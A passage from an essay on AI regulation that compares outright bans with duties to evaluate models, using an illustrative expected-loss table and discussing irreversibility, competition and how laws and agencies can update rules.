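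Hartzog and colleagues make the main opposing argument, calling audits, transparency, ethical principles and similar measures "half measures" when legislators rely on them alone. They argue that companies have repeatedly turned such procedures into box-ticking. Even a system that passes every check may be harmful. Making a surveillance tool more accurate, for example, also makes it more powerful. Legislators who go straight to safeguards skip the question of whether the system should exist.

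The main example is facial recognition. Legislators and companies responded with transparency, ethical principles, consent, and attempts to reduce bias, while other companies collected enormous numbers of photographs from the internet. If this pattern is general, a duty could keep up with the technology and still fail, because by the time the reports showed a problem, too many people would depend on the product for a ban to be politically possible. The EU later banned the untargeted scraping of faces, so a late ban is possible, but Clearview had already built its database.

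The essay is less opposed to duties than its title suggests. Hartzog and colleagues reject a ban on all AI and accept that rules about specific technologies may go out of date. They want companies to owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duty of loyalty would combine a general ban on acting against users' interests, which would cover new kinds of betrayal, with specific rules for the situations where betrayal is most tempting. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a broad ban with precise lists.

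Their outright bans apply to uses of AI, such as emotion recognition, social scoring and fully automated firing. They also consider the debate about human extinction a distraction from present harms. Their argument therefore gives little direct support to a ban on training a powerful general model, but it does show that a duty to study a product is inadequate if nobody can act on a bad result.

### What each kind of error costs

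A simple calculation can compare these policies. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous one costs society 1,000 units, and that releasing a safe one brings a benefit of 10. An evaluation costs 0.1, catches 80% of the dangerous models, and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. If a failed evaluation blocks release, the expected loss per model is

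0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.80) + 0.99 × 10 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 2.595.

The first term is the harm from dangerous models that pass, the second is the benefit lost when safe models fail, and the third is the cost of the test. The table shows the same calculation for other policies. The calculation for a ban on listed capabilities assumes that the ban also stops 5% of safe models by mistake, and that nobody needs a test to see whether the ban covers a model.

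| Policy | Harm from dangerous releases | Benefit lost from safe models | Cost of tests | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total ban | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Evaluation that can stop release | 2 | 0.495 | 0.1 | 2.595 |
| Evaluation with no consequence | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Listed ban covering 80% of dangerous models | 2 | 0.495 | 0 | 2.495 |
| Listed ban covering 40% | 6 | 0.495 | 0 | 6.495 |
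| Evaluation that can stop release but catches only 40% | 6 | 0.495 | 0.1 | 6.595 |

An evaluation is far more useful when a bad result can stop the release. If the developer can ignore the result, requiring the evaluation is slightly worse than having no rule, because it adds a cost without preventing any harm. In this example, a duty to evaluate therefore reduces harm only if it is backed by a conditional ban or some other strong pressure.

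The total ban is a poor choice at these numbers, but it becomes better than a good evaluation once the loss from a dangerous release exceeds about 4,650. A worse evaluation strengthens the case for the ban, since that threshold falls to about 1,550 if the evaluation catches only 40% of dangerous models.

The listed ban and the evaluation perform almost equally well when they catch the same share of dangerous models. Because testing has a cost, the evaluation is better only if its detection rate exceeds the list's coverage by more than one percentage point. Suppose both start at 80%, and the list's coverage falls by ten points a year while the evaluation's detection rate falls by five. After four years the list covers 40% and the evaluation catches 60%, so their losses are 6.495 and 4.595. If the evaluation's detection rate falls faster instead, the list does better by a similar margin. The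 comparison therefore depends on which rule becomes outdated faster, which can't be determined from whether it is a ban or a duty.

The assumption that the list can be applied without a test is reasonable for visible practices, such as publishing a model's weights, but unrealistic for hidden capabilities. If the list covers 80% of dangerous models and a test finds 80% of those, the ban stops 64% of dangerous models. With the cost of the test included, the expected loss rises to 4.195. A ban on listed capabilities therefore becomes less effective when either the list or the test goes out of date.

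The example also suggests why developers might resent even a good evaluation. The evaluation would stop 5.75% of all models, and about six in seven of those would be safe, because safe models are much more common. A company could truthfully complain that most refusals were mistakes, and a regulator would need considerable political support to keep refusing.

### Irreversible harm, learning and competition

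The calculation averages losses over many releases, which makes sense if society can recover from each loss. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harms, though experts disagree about how likely this is. Because a government can lift a ban later, waiting for better information has extra value when the harm it might prevent may be permanent. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient who dies before an AI-designed drug is ready. But a temporary ban gives up much less than the total ban in the table, because it only delays most of the benefits.

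The law could also distinguish between releases by how easily a developer can reverse them. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. A legislature might therefore require stronger evidence before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model than before a company releases it under supervision through its own service. Reporting rules could also take reversibility into account. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act that found no way to escalate a report on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible, or to add together related incidents that are too small to report individually.

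The table treats every model as a separate case, so it leaves out what developers learn from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a new model. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the recent cybersecurity incidents.

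This makes evaluations without consequences look better than they do in the table. Suppose requiring them for one year teaches researchers enough to raise detection from 40% to 80% the next year, when a failed test can stop a release. Each later model then causes 4 units less expected harm, which is forty times the cost of an evaluation. A total ban on development would prevent some of this learning because there would be no new models to study. A ban on release would preserve more of it, but researchers would still miss what they could learn from wide public use.

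Competition can weaken either kind of rule. If one developer holds back a dangerous model and a rival outside the law's reach releases a similar one, the public suffers the harm anyway and the careful developer loses sales. A duty to evaluate also puts careful developers at a disadvantage among the companies it covers, because those with the most thorough tests will find the most reasons to stop. A legislature can reduce this problem by having the same independent evaluator test every company's models. A clear ban applies equally to all of them without such an evaluator, if officials can detect violations. But a ban on a named capability rewards whichever company first finds a profitable substitute that the law does not mention.

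### Updating the law

A test that goes out of date quickly can outperform a list that goes out of date slowly if the test is updated more often. Suppose each update restores the share of dangerous models detected to 80%. A list that loses ten points a year and is updated every four years detects 60% on average, while a test that loses forty points a year but is updated every six months detects 70%. Developers and evaluators can write a new test in weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute.

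Legislatures sometimes act faster. A wave of sexualised Grok images on X began in late December 2025, and the EU's ban on systems that produce such material without consent applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months later. The ban came this quickly partly because a bill to amend the AI Act was already under negotiation, and legislators cannot rely on having a suitable bill available whenever a new danger appears.

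A review clause at least requires someone to check whether the law still works. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission must review the AI Act's list of banned practices each year, but it also cannot change the list itself. Legislators may ignore good advice from reviewers who have no power to act on it.

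Delegated powers are faster because an agency can change the details of a rule itself, as the Commission can with the AI Act's compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace compute as the measure, as well as change the threshold, which would help if training compute became a poor guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more doubtful, because even a competent agency would have to find a better measure, and nobody has yet found one.

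A legislature could also keep a ban current by letting an agency add newly discovered capabilities to it. Each addition might lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it. Britain has used temporary orders of this kind for new drugs. In the United States, the statute would have to grant this power clearly. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so an agency could not safely stretch an old definition to cover a new danger.

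A statute can also require developers to follow the state of the art, as defined by technical standards that engineers can revise without a vote in parliament. But if companies need a published standard to know what to do, a late standard can delay the law, as happened with the EU's duties for high-risk systems. Companies also have more engineers to send to standards committees than civil society groups do, so they may have too much influence over the standards.

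Developers can update their own safety frameworks faster than any of these bodies can act, but the updates are not always improvements. A legislature could let a developer tighten its thresholds immediately but require a regulator's approval to loosen them. Similarly, it could let an agency that maintains a ban add a dangerous capability to it immediately but require public evidence before removing one. Both rules would allow a quick response to new dangers, but they would keep some restrictions in place longer than necessary.
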